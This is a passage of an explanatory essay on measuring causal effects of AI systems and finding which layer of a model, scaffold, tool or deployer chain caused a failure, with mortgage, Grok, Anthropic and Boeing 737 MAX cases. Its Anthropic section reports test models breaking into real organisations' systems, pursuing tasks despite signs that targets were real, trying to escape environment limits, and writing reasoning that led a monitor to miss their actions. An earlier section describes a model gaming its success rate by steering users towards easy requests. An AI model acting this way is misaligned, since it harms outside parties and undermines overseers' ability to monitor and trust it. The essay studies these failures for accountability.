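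Held-out groups are better still. A lender, or several lenders acting together, could send a random share of applications to human underwriters for as long as the agent is in use. This costs money, and the groups have to be large. Better methods can reduce the cost, as *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2015) showed for advertising.

Choosing a better outcome to measure can reduce the data and time needed far more than choosing a better method. Suppose the agent overvalues houses by 2% on average, and the differences between its valuations and careful human appraisals have a standard deviation of 10%. Because each house has both valuations, the investigator needs only about 8σ²/δ² = 8 × 10²/2² = 200 houses to detect the overvaluation. The test based on defaults needs 115,200 loans and a wait of several years. But the investigator must already suspect the valuations, because someone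 who checks 200 different quantities at the usual 5% threshold should expect about ten false alarms even if nothing is wrong.

Firms may also have reasons not to keep or share such records. Fish and colleagues quote a prominent law firm's advice that companies should disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat disclosure as communication with competitors. An authority with the power to demand the records could overcome this reluctance.

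Even a well-designed held-out group works only if the agent's decisions don't affect it. If the agent's easy loan approvals push up house prices across a city, they also change the prospects of the held-out borrowers, whom human underwriters approved.

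## Cause and effect when AI systems and their surroundings adapt to each other

The mortgage agent and the housing market can adapt to each other. Sellers respond to the agent's valuations and the agent learns from the resulting sales, so an investigator has trouble finding anyone the agent has not affected.

A causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. For one borrower, the agent's effect is the difference between how the loan turned out and how it would have turned out if a human had handled the application. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same borrower, but in a randomised experiment each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other.

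### When one loan affects another

This reasoning assumes that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which statisticians call the no-interference assumption. A unit is whatever the experimenter assigns, such as a loan application or a shop. The assumption often fails in markets. Suppose two buyers want the same house, and the agent handles one loan application while a human handles the other. The agent approves a large loan, so the first buyer outbids the second, who then pays more for another house. An experiment would count the second loan as untreated, even though the agent affected it.

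When there is interference, the effect on one adopter can differ from the effect of everyone adopting. A buyer with an AI tool for writing offers may win more houses, but if every buyer has the tool, buyers as a group win no more houses than before.

Suppose the mortgage agent handles half the applications in a city. Its tilt towards approval adds 0.5 percentage points to the default rate of its own borrowers. It also raises house prices, so all borrowers take out larger loans, and this adds 0.3 points to the default rate of both groups. The default rate is then 10.8% among the agent's borrowers and 10.3% among the rest, so the experiment measures a difference of 0.5 points. If the agent handled every application and its effect on prices doubled, the default rate would be 11.1%, which is 1.1 points higher than without the agent. Rising prices could also reduce defaults for a while, because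 borrowers who couldn't keep up their payments could sell their houses for more than they owed.

In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias on Airbnb, a website where hosts rent out homes. They tested a higher fee for hosts. If only some hosts pay it, guests may switch to the others. Simply comparing the two groups of hosts then counts each switch twice, as a loss for one host and a gain for another. If every host paid the fee, guests could not avoid it by switching.

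The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters. They assigned the fee listing by listing in a random quarter of the clusters and by whole cluster in the rest, so that close competitors there paid the same fee. The listing-by-listing estimate was that the fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing. Assigning the fee by whole cluster lowered the estimate by about 20%, to roughly 0.28. The true bias in the listing-by-listing estimate was probably larger than that 20%, because guests could still switch between clusters.

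### Models that change the data used to test them

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would influence the outcomes it aimed to predict, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of this problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

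Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that result when people act on its predictions. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) measures the model's error on a case *Z*. A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if no other settings would give a lower average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

θₛ = arg min E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ).

Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model again. For a suitably smooth loss, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

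ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the settings change by one unit, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. γ is the least the loss can curve upwards around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. Otherwise retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, any prediction of at least a half makes the outcome 0 and any lower prediction makes it 1, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

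A stable model can look accurate because it can only be tested on data it helped to shape. Such a test does not show what would have happened under another model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds that the original theory leaves out the case where no model is deployed, so it cannot define the effect of deploying one.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a model can pass every test of calibration, meaning that its predictions are right on average in every group, while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a lender offers harsh terms to applicants with a predicted default risk of 50%, and half of them default. If the same applicants had a predicted risk of zero, they would get easy terms and all of them would repay. A model that gave everyone a risk of 50% would be perfectly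 calibrated, but its records would contain no sign that another model could have prevented the defaults.

### A small error and a large effect

In the mortgage example, suppose that the typical house price in a city, in thousands of dollars, is

*y* = 20 + 0.9θ,

where θ is the agent's typical valuation. The vendor retrains the agent on recent sales every quarter. Without the tilt, each retraining sets the valuation equal to the latest price, and both settle at 200, because 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200.

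With the tilt, each retraining sets the valuation 5 above the latest price. The two now settle where θ = *y* + 5, at a valuation of 250 and a price of 245. The vendor's monitoring shows an error of 5, about 2% of the price, but the tilt has raised prices by 45.

The error looks even smaller at first. The first tilted valuation is 205, which raises the price to 204.5, so a monitor that compares valuations with the sales that follow shows an error of 0.5. The price takes 22 rounds of retraining, or five and a half years, to cover 90% of the distance to its new level. Anyone watching the market would see a long boom that gradually slowed. Human appraisals would also understate the effect, because appraisers rely on recent sales too and would value the typical house at about 245.

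The damage depends on how strongly prices respond to valuations. If *a* is the slope, here 0.9, and *b* is the tilt, the price rises by *ab*/(1 − *a*).

| Slope | Rise in prices due to the tilt | Error the monitor eventually shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 |

With squared-error loss, γ equals β and ε is the slope, so retraining settles whenever the slope is below 1. At a slope of 1 or more, the tilt would push prices up without limit, which would be much easier to notice.

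The slope of 0.9 is invented, but there is evidence that valuations affect real prices. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, studied the Zestimate, an automated valuation that the property website Zillow publishes, in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the seller's asking price by 0.73% on average. After listing, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08% for a given asking price. Zillow then used both asking prices and sale prices to update its valuations.

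Fu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this loop does not make errors persist. In their simulations, disturbances died out because each change caused a smaller change in turn, and because high and low errors partly cancelled when Zillow averaged over comparable homes. Differences between neighbourhoods that arose when the COVID-19 emergency began in March 2020 also faded within months.

That is good evidence against a runaway loop, but both tests cover only one-time disturbances. With a slope of 0.9, a single error of 5 would also fade, by a tenth each quarter. The mortgage agent's tilt lasts because every retraining adds it again, and averaging over homes doesn't remove a tilt they all share. The harm could still be slight if the true slope is low.

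### People who change their behaviour

The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of policy forecasts in 1976. Economists had predicted the effects of new policies using relationships estimated from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. Lucas argued that people base their plans partly on the policy in force, so a new policy changes their behaviour and the old relationship may no longer hold.

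Lenders could make this mistake with a rule based on old loan files. Suppose the files show that borrowers rarely default when a loan is at most 80% of the house's value, as estimated by human appraisers. If the tilted agent values a house at 250, the rule allows a loan of 200, which is the whole price the house would have had without the tilt. The rule would no longer give lenders the margin of safety it had in the old files.

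People's choices also complicate comparisons between those who use an algorithm and those who refuse it. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) tested such comparisons on four Twitter features, with millions of users in each study. Twitter had randomly withheld each feature from some users. The rest received it by default but could switch it off, and between 1% and 10% did. The random groups gave the researchers a reliable estimate of each feature's effect, which they could use to check the comparison between users who kept the feature and those who switched it off.

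For personalised emails, phone notifications and timelines, the comparison suggested that personalisation reduced the time people spent on Twitter, when it actually increased that time. For a filter that hid low-quality notifications, the comparison got the direction right but exaggerated the effect 2.5 to 5 times. Adjusting for up to twelve characteristics of each account did not solve the problem. Platforms let people choose partly because nobody can model their preferences well, but the comparison works only for someone who can, which Milli and colleagues call a "Catch-22". An investigator comparing borrowers who accepted the agent's valuation with those who asked for a human one would face the same difficulty.

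Even when users are randomly assigned to models, comparing the models' success rates can mislead, because users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which two models draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on 30%. The new model's first drafts are also better, so more of its users go on to make difficult requests. Over two rounds, the new model's success rate is 81% and the old one's is 87%, so a company that relied on these rates would keep the worse model.

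A model could also exploit this effect in the other direction by steering users towards easier requests, which, as Li points out, can raise its overall score without making it better at any kind of request. The company could then mistake misalignment for progress. Reporting the success rate and frequency of each kind of request separately would expose the change, provided the company distinguishes the right kinds.

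### Experiments on agents that interact

Agents can affect each other too, so a thousand interacting agents may not count as a thousand observations. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of a model, identical except for their private briefings, discuss how to divide a budget. After 30 rounds, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had changed by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies with the same briefings that had not interacted. The researchers conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation.

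Conversation may not be the main cause of the drift. Copies that did a similar amount of writing alone showed roughly three-quarters of the extra change, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The advice to count groups still seems right, because agents with a shared history can affect each other's results whatever caused this drift.

Better statistical methods can recover some effects despite interference. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) considers a platform that knows only the probability that each account is human and does not know which accounts influence each other. The method compares large groups of accounts that differ in their expected share of humans and in how many receive a treatment over time. It estimates how each group's average outcome depends on the treatment and on the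 platform's previous average, then projects what would happen to the humans if everyone or no one received the treatment.

The method accurately recovered the effect on humans in a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the bots. It relies on randomly assigned treatment, large groups and a particular mathematical model of how influence spreads. It also needs the amount of treatment to vary, and that variation ends once everyone is treated all the time.

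### What experiments can recover

Experimenters can still learn about some causes when everything reacts to everything else, because they can often assign the treatment to a whole market instead of to individuals within it.

| Design | What it recovers | Main weakness | Once everyone has adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out random applications | Effect on one more adopter | The agent also affects the held-out group | Possible only if lenders withdraw the agent from some applications |
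| Assign whole cities at random | Effect of a whole city adopting | There are few cities, and buyers move between them | Possible only if lenders withdraw the agent from some cities |
| Introduce the agent city by city | Effect of adopting earlier rather than later | Early cities may differ from late ones | Only past comparisons remain |
| Switch a whole market on and off | Effect of the whole market adopting | Effects may outlast each period | Possible if someone can switch the agent off |

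Assigning whole cities suits the mortgage example best. The feedback that keeps the vendor's monitored error small also makes prices differ between cities, with prices of 245 where lenders use the tilted agent and 200 where they use one without the tilt. A gap of more than 20% could be detectable even with a modest number of cities. The experiment would still miss effects that reach every city, such as a change in national interest rates caused by the extra lending.

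Introducing the agent city by city gives a similar comparison while some cities are still waiting, and choosing the order at random would remove the worry about early adopters. Staggering the rollout among lenders in the same city would be less useful, because their borrowers compete for the same houses.

The fourth design, the switchback, is common in ride-hailing. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) explains that a new pricing rule for some drivers changes how the others behave, so companies switch the rule on and off for the whole city at random times. This can estimate the effect of permanent deployment if the influence of each period ends within a known time, typically one or two hours for surge pricing.

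Effects that linger after a switch can badly distort the results of a switchback experiment. According to *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), discarding the data just after each switch greatly reduces the error if these effects fade quickly enough. A company may also be running other experiments at the same time, a problem that *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) examines.

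House prices adjust too slowly for a short switchback to measure the tilt's full effect. If the vendor removed the tilt for one quarter after prices had settled at 245, the agent would value the typical house at 245 and the price would fall to 240.5. The vendor would measure an effect of 4.5, a tenth of the true one. The vendor would have to leave the tilt off for more than five years to see 90% of the fall.

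### After everyone has adopted

Even if every lender uses the agent, investigators can still learn from changes to it. Zillow published valuations for 104 million homes, so Fu and colleagues could not rely on homes without a valuation for comparison. They used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019, which suddenly changed the valuations of most properties for reasons unrelated to any particular sale. They could then estimate how prices respond to valuations, but not what the market would have been like without valuations.

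The mortgage vendor could create such evidence on purpose by releasing each update in randomly chosen cities first. If an update removed the scaffold's second search for a comparable sale, comparing cities with and without the update would show how that search had affected prices. Such comparisons would not reveal the tilt if every version contained it.

Withdrawing the agent from randomly chosen cities would avoid that problem, but it would measure the effect of removing the agent, which may differ from the effect of never having had it. Owners who bought at 245 may refuse to sell for less, which would keep prices up after the tilt was gone. Lenders would also need human appraisers, and few might be left after years of universal adoption.

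## Finding the faulty layer in a chain of models, tools and deployers

An experiment on whole cities could prove that the mortgage agent inflates house prices but not show which part of the agent to repair. The agent has several layers, run by different companies. An AI developer trained the general-purpose base model, and the vendor added the fine-tune and the scaffold. Tools and data bring in outside information, and the hosting layer provides the servers that run the model. The deployer, a lender, chooses settings such as loan limits, and the user, a loan officer, enters the applications.

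In the mortgage example, control and records might divide up like this:

| Layer | Who controls it | Records it leaves | Who can normally read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | AI developer | Training data, test results | The developer |
| Fine-tune | Vendor | Old loan files, training settings | The vendor |
| Scaffold | Vendor | Code, prompts, a log of each step | The vendor |
| Tools and data | Data company | Queries received, sales returned | The data company, and the vendor for its own queries |
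| Hosting | Cloud company | Server logs, software versions | The cloud company, and the vendor in part |
| Deployer's settings | Lender | Past limits and thresholds | The lender |
| User | Loan officer | Applications, manual overrides | The lender |

Nobody can read all of these records, although the vendor comes closest.

### Swapping one part at a time

The most direct way to find a faulty layer is to replace one part, keep the rest and see whether the fault goes away. Suppose a system's house valuations are too high because its scaffold looks up a second comparable sale only when the first gives a low valuation. The asking price is $300,000, and each comparable sale is equally likely to point to $290,000 or $310,000. Half of the valuations start at $310,000 and stay there. The other half are redone using a second sale, and these average $300,000. The overall average is therefore $305,000,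 although every sale is genuine and the model reads each one correctly.

Replacing the base model, the data supplier or the cloud company would leave the average valuation at $305,000. Replacing the scaffold with one that never searched twice would lower it to $300,000, but only the vendor can do that. A lender could learn from human appraisals that the valuations are too high, but not why.

Swapping one component at a time can also miss two faults when either is enough to cause the failure. Suppose a fair valuation is $290,000 and the agent approves the loan only if its own valuation reaches the asking price of $300,000. The scaffold adds $15,000 and a bias in the fine-tune adds $12,000. Removing either one leaves the valuation above $300,000, so the loan is still approved. An investigator who looked only at approvals would conclude that neither component mattered, but comparing the valuations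 would show both effects.

### Two sound layers that fail together

Sometimes no layer is faulty on its own. Suppose the data tool returns every comparable sale, as its manual promises, and lists the highest price first. The scaffold reads the first three sales, which is sensible with the many tools that list the closest matches first. For one house the sales are $340,000, $320,000, $300,000, $280,000 and $260,000. If closeness has nothing to do with price, the average valuations are:

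| | Tool lists highest price first | Tool lists closest match first |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold reads first three sales | $320,000 | $300,000 |
| Scaffold reads every sale | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Replacing either part removes the fault, so the swap test implicates both. Each company can truthfully say that its product works with other companies' products. More testing can't settle which company should change its product, because that depends on what they promised each other and perhaps on whose change is cheaper.

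### The decisive error

Researchers who study teams of AI agents apply a similar test to single steps. They work from a trace, the recorded sequence of a system's messages and actions, and call the task failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the trace τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*, replace it with a correct action, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the new trace τ⁽*ⁱ*,*ᵗ*⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

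*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽*ⁱ*,*ᵗ*⁾) = 0.

More than one step can meet this condition. Suppose a data agent copies a sale price of $290,000 as $390,000, and a valuation agent uses the wrong figure. A reviewing agent, whose job is to check figures against their source, misses the error. Correct copying would have prevented the bad valuation, and so would a proper review. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest such step, which makes the data agent responsible.

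Other researchers use different rules. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching an error and missed it, they hold that agent responsible, so here they would name the reviewer. The method in *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each qualifying step explains the failure, and it could identify either agent as responsible. Researchers could therefore agree on every fact in the trace and still blame different agents.

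Choosing the earliest fault is therefore a convention. It gives a single answer, and fixing a fault at its source protects everyone downstream. But the earliest fault isn't always the best one to fix. If data agents make a hundred different copying mistakes, a better reviewer might prevent more harm than correcting any one of them.

The definition also handles some cases badly. Zhang and colleagues specify that the steps after the correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would let a trivial early slip qualify, because the adjustment would also repair a serious mistake that came after it. And if two faults are each enough to get a bad loan approved, correcting either one alone doesn't help, so no step qualifies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, deal with this by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their cases,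 they blame the third agent, which invented an answer from incomplete information about a programming language that the first agent had found and the second had passed on.

### How often the methods find the right step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of those systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgements.

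The researchers then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% correct, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Showing it one step at a time worked best for identifying the step, but the score of 14.2% was barely better than the 12% or so expected from guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero.

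Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not what it had read. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three systems and also recorded every prompt, input and setting. They tested the same methods with and without this information, then let one method rerun the system from a suspected step. In September, Wang and colleagues tried to separate decisive errors from minor ones by mapping how the steps depended on one another. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that traces an error forwards from its source and also looks for agents stuck in a loop.

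| Study | What the method received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs, with and without the correct answer | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs and the correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full traces and the correct answer | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, plus reruns | 67% | 33% |
| Wang and colleagues | Outputs and the correct answer | Not reported | 45% (assembled systems), 21% (hand-designed) |
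| Liao and colleagues | Outputs only | 67% (assembled systems), 74% (hand-designed) | 50% (assembled systems), 33% (hand-designed) |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Chen and colleagues used their own set of failures, while the others used Who&When. Wang and colleagues' figures are averages over six models, while Liao and colleagues' come from GPT-4o, which did better with their method than three newer models. Liao and colleagues also had a model judge whether each correction would have worked, without rerunning anything. None of the scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

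Full traces help show whether an agent failed because it reasoned badly or because it had bad information. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. Even with full traces, early mistakes were hard to find. Early planning mistakes often showed no effect until much later. In Magentic-One, the method located 8% of decisive errors in the first third of a trace and 52% in the last third.

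Zhang and colleagues found that although the methods were unreliable on single failures, all of them correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures overall. The overall result may matter more for the mortgage agent, because a tilt in the agent's decisions recurs across loans, so an investigator could still find its source despite many wrong answers about individual loans. But all these benchmarks start from a task that has clearly failed, whereas many loans default without any mistake by the agent.

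In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and distinguished 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of their three broad categories as 42% for specification issues, 37% for "inter-agent misalignment" and 21% for poor checking of results. Misalignment here has the narrower meaning of agents failing to coordinate, whatever their aims, for example by withholding information or ignoring each other's input.

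These categories describe what went wrong but don't identify the layer that caused it. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists disobeying the task's requirements under "specification issues", although the term suggests that whoever wrote the instructions is at fault. Either a badly trained model or a confusing prompt could cause that failure.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update the night before had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, removing pieces of the instructions to see what changed, and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told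 it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI emphasised that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

Within four days, Musk and xAI between them blamed the users, the model and the scaffold. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, the day xAI's statement blamed the scaffold, he wrote that he had spent hours on Grok's standing instructions but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces.

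These explanations are compatible. If xAI's ablations were sound, the restored lines were a decisive error, since Grok would have behaved properly without them. But none of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so the content must have come from the model's training or from posts it read. Grok wasn't only echoing users, because Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came unprompted. Testing a different model with the same instructions would help show how much the model itself contributed, but xAI's statement does not mention such a test. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathered probably all contributed.

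Blaming the scaffold was convenient for xAI because it implied that its main product was not at fault. It was the company's second such explanation in two months. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company blamed a "rogue employee" when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa that May. However, instructions are also the layer a company can test and repair within days, whereas retraining a model takes much longer.

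A later fault in Grok 4 arose from the interaction between the model and its search tool. According to xAI's account, quoted by Willison, users asked the model for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Looking up an unknown fact is reasonable, and the search tool returned what was there. xAI responded by changing the prompts, so a company may repair a different layer from the one where the fault began.

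### Intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's account of a more serious case changed as it gathered evidence. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is a scaffold) and attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) placed the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment", which sounds more like Irregular's fault.

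In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its judgement. It now considered the models misaligned because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

The strongest evidence concerned Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then reran the incident from chosen points with edited evidence. At one of them, clearer signs of a real target raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in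 about 45% of runs with or without the clearer signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet made it abandon its original plan every time, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

At least two layers, and perhaps three, meet the criterion for a decisive error. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. In reruns, a reminder of which ones were stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A different model would also have lowered the risk. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. However, a simulation may be a poor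 guide to what those models would do to real targets.

The "earliest" rule identifies the open connection as the fault, much as Anthropic did in July. An investigator who stopped there would have closed the connection and left the model's recklessness in place. Mythos 5 also tried to get around the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs on simulated programming tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic looked further back, searching its training process for the origin of the biased reasoning, but found no definite root cause.

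The case also qualifies the finding that fuller traces help. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. An agent's reasoning may partly be an argument for continuing, whereas prompts and tool results record the information it received.

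### The accountability horizon

Anthropic could investigate this way because it controlled the model and had the transcripts. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. If they had, their logs would have shown an intruder but not the prompt, the test or the misconfiguration behind it.

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe AI services as supply chains in which data flows between many firms. A firm usually knows the companies it deals with directly, but knows less and less about those further along the chain. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm cannot question a company or hold it to account without knowing that the company is involved.

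Each firm in the chain has a limited view of the firms upstream and downstream of it. A mortgage lender knows its vendor but may never have heard of the data company. The data company sees queries about house sales but no loans, and the developer of the base model may not know that anyone uses it for mortgages. If valuations come out too high because the data tool lists the highest prices first and the scaffold reads only the first three, the lender is harmed but can't see either cause.

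Better methods of failure attribution would not let a lender investigate further along the chain, because they need records the lender doesn't have. Contracts could give lenders a right to those records, and a regulator could demand them from every firm at once, whichever firm is legally responsible. The records would also have to share a reference number, so that an investigator could match a loan to the vendor's log and the data company's query. A vendor that wanted to keep its scaffold secret could still run the swaps itself, on houses the lenders chose, and hand over only the valuations, but the lenders would have to trust that it had really made the swaps.

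## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the blaming of pilots

After an accident in a complicated system, the person at the controls may be the only part of it that outsiders can see. Misattribution to the nearest human means treating that person's actions as the main cause when an earlier cause mattered more. Sometimes the nearest human is the main cause, as when a drunk driver hits a tree, so a claim of misattribution needs evidence about the other causes. There is an unusual amount of such evidence about the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, but investigators still disagree about how much the pilots contributed.

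### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over it. This can happen by accident or on purpose. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

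Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the system's structure puts the blame on the operator. For example, US certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled and lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the aircraft's angle had become so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing sensors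 of that type. The pilots did make a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover.

Not every accident with automation creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians' only sign of a malfunction was patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. The 737 MAX crashes were highly publicised immediately, and the pilots, like the operators in Elish's main examples, knew that something was wrong but were poorly placed to correct it.

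### What the MCAS software did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up further when it was already high. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS also kept the MAX's handling close enough to the older model's for pilots to switch without simulator training.

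MCAS worked as follows.

1. It could act only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up.
2. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

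A sensor stuck on a high reading turned this into a loop. Each use of the trim switches reset MCAS, so if a pilot corrected only part of each movement, the stabiliser ended every cycle further nose-down. The pilots could break the loop by correcting every movement fully or by using two cut-out switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor and left them to move it by turning a wheel by hand.

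Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the limit was 2.5°, about four times as much. At the normal rate of 0.27° a second, a full movement took just over nine seconds. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, records that Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator after this change and kept the same rating. But KNKT found that none of these tests had let the stabiliser move the full 2.5°.

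### Why one sensor was enough

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A "hazardous" rating would have required the chance of sensor failure to be below one in ten million, which generally means using two sensors. It would also have required a detailed analysis of what a single failure could do.

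Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would react within three seconds, trim away the extra force on the controls, and use the cut-out switches if the movement continued. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would correct each activation. As the NTSB notes, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed such assumptions.

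Boeing tested the assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In real flight, a false high reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews therefore faced several problems at once, while the test pilots had only one to recognise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents it gave the FAA.

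The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS. An alert should have appeared whenever the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing learned of the error soon after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and postponed the fix until the next software update.

### Three flights

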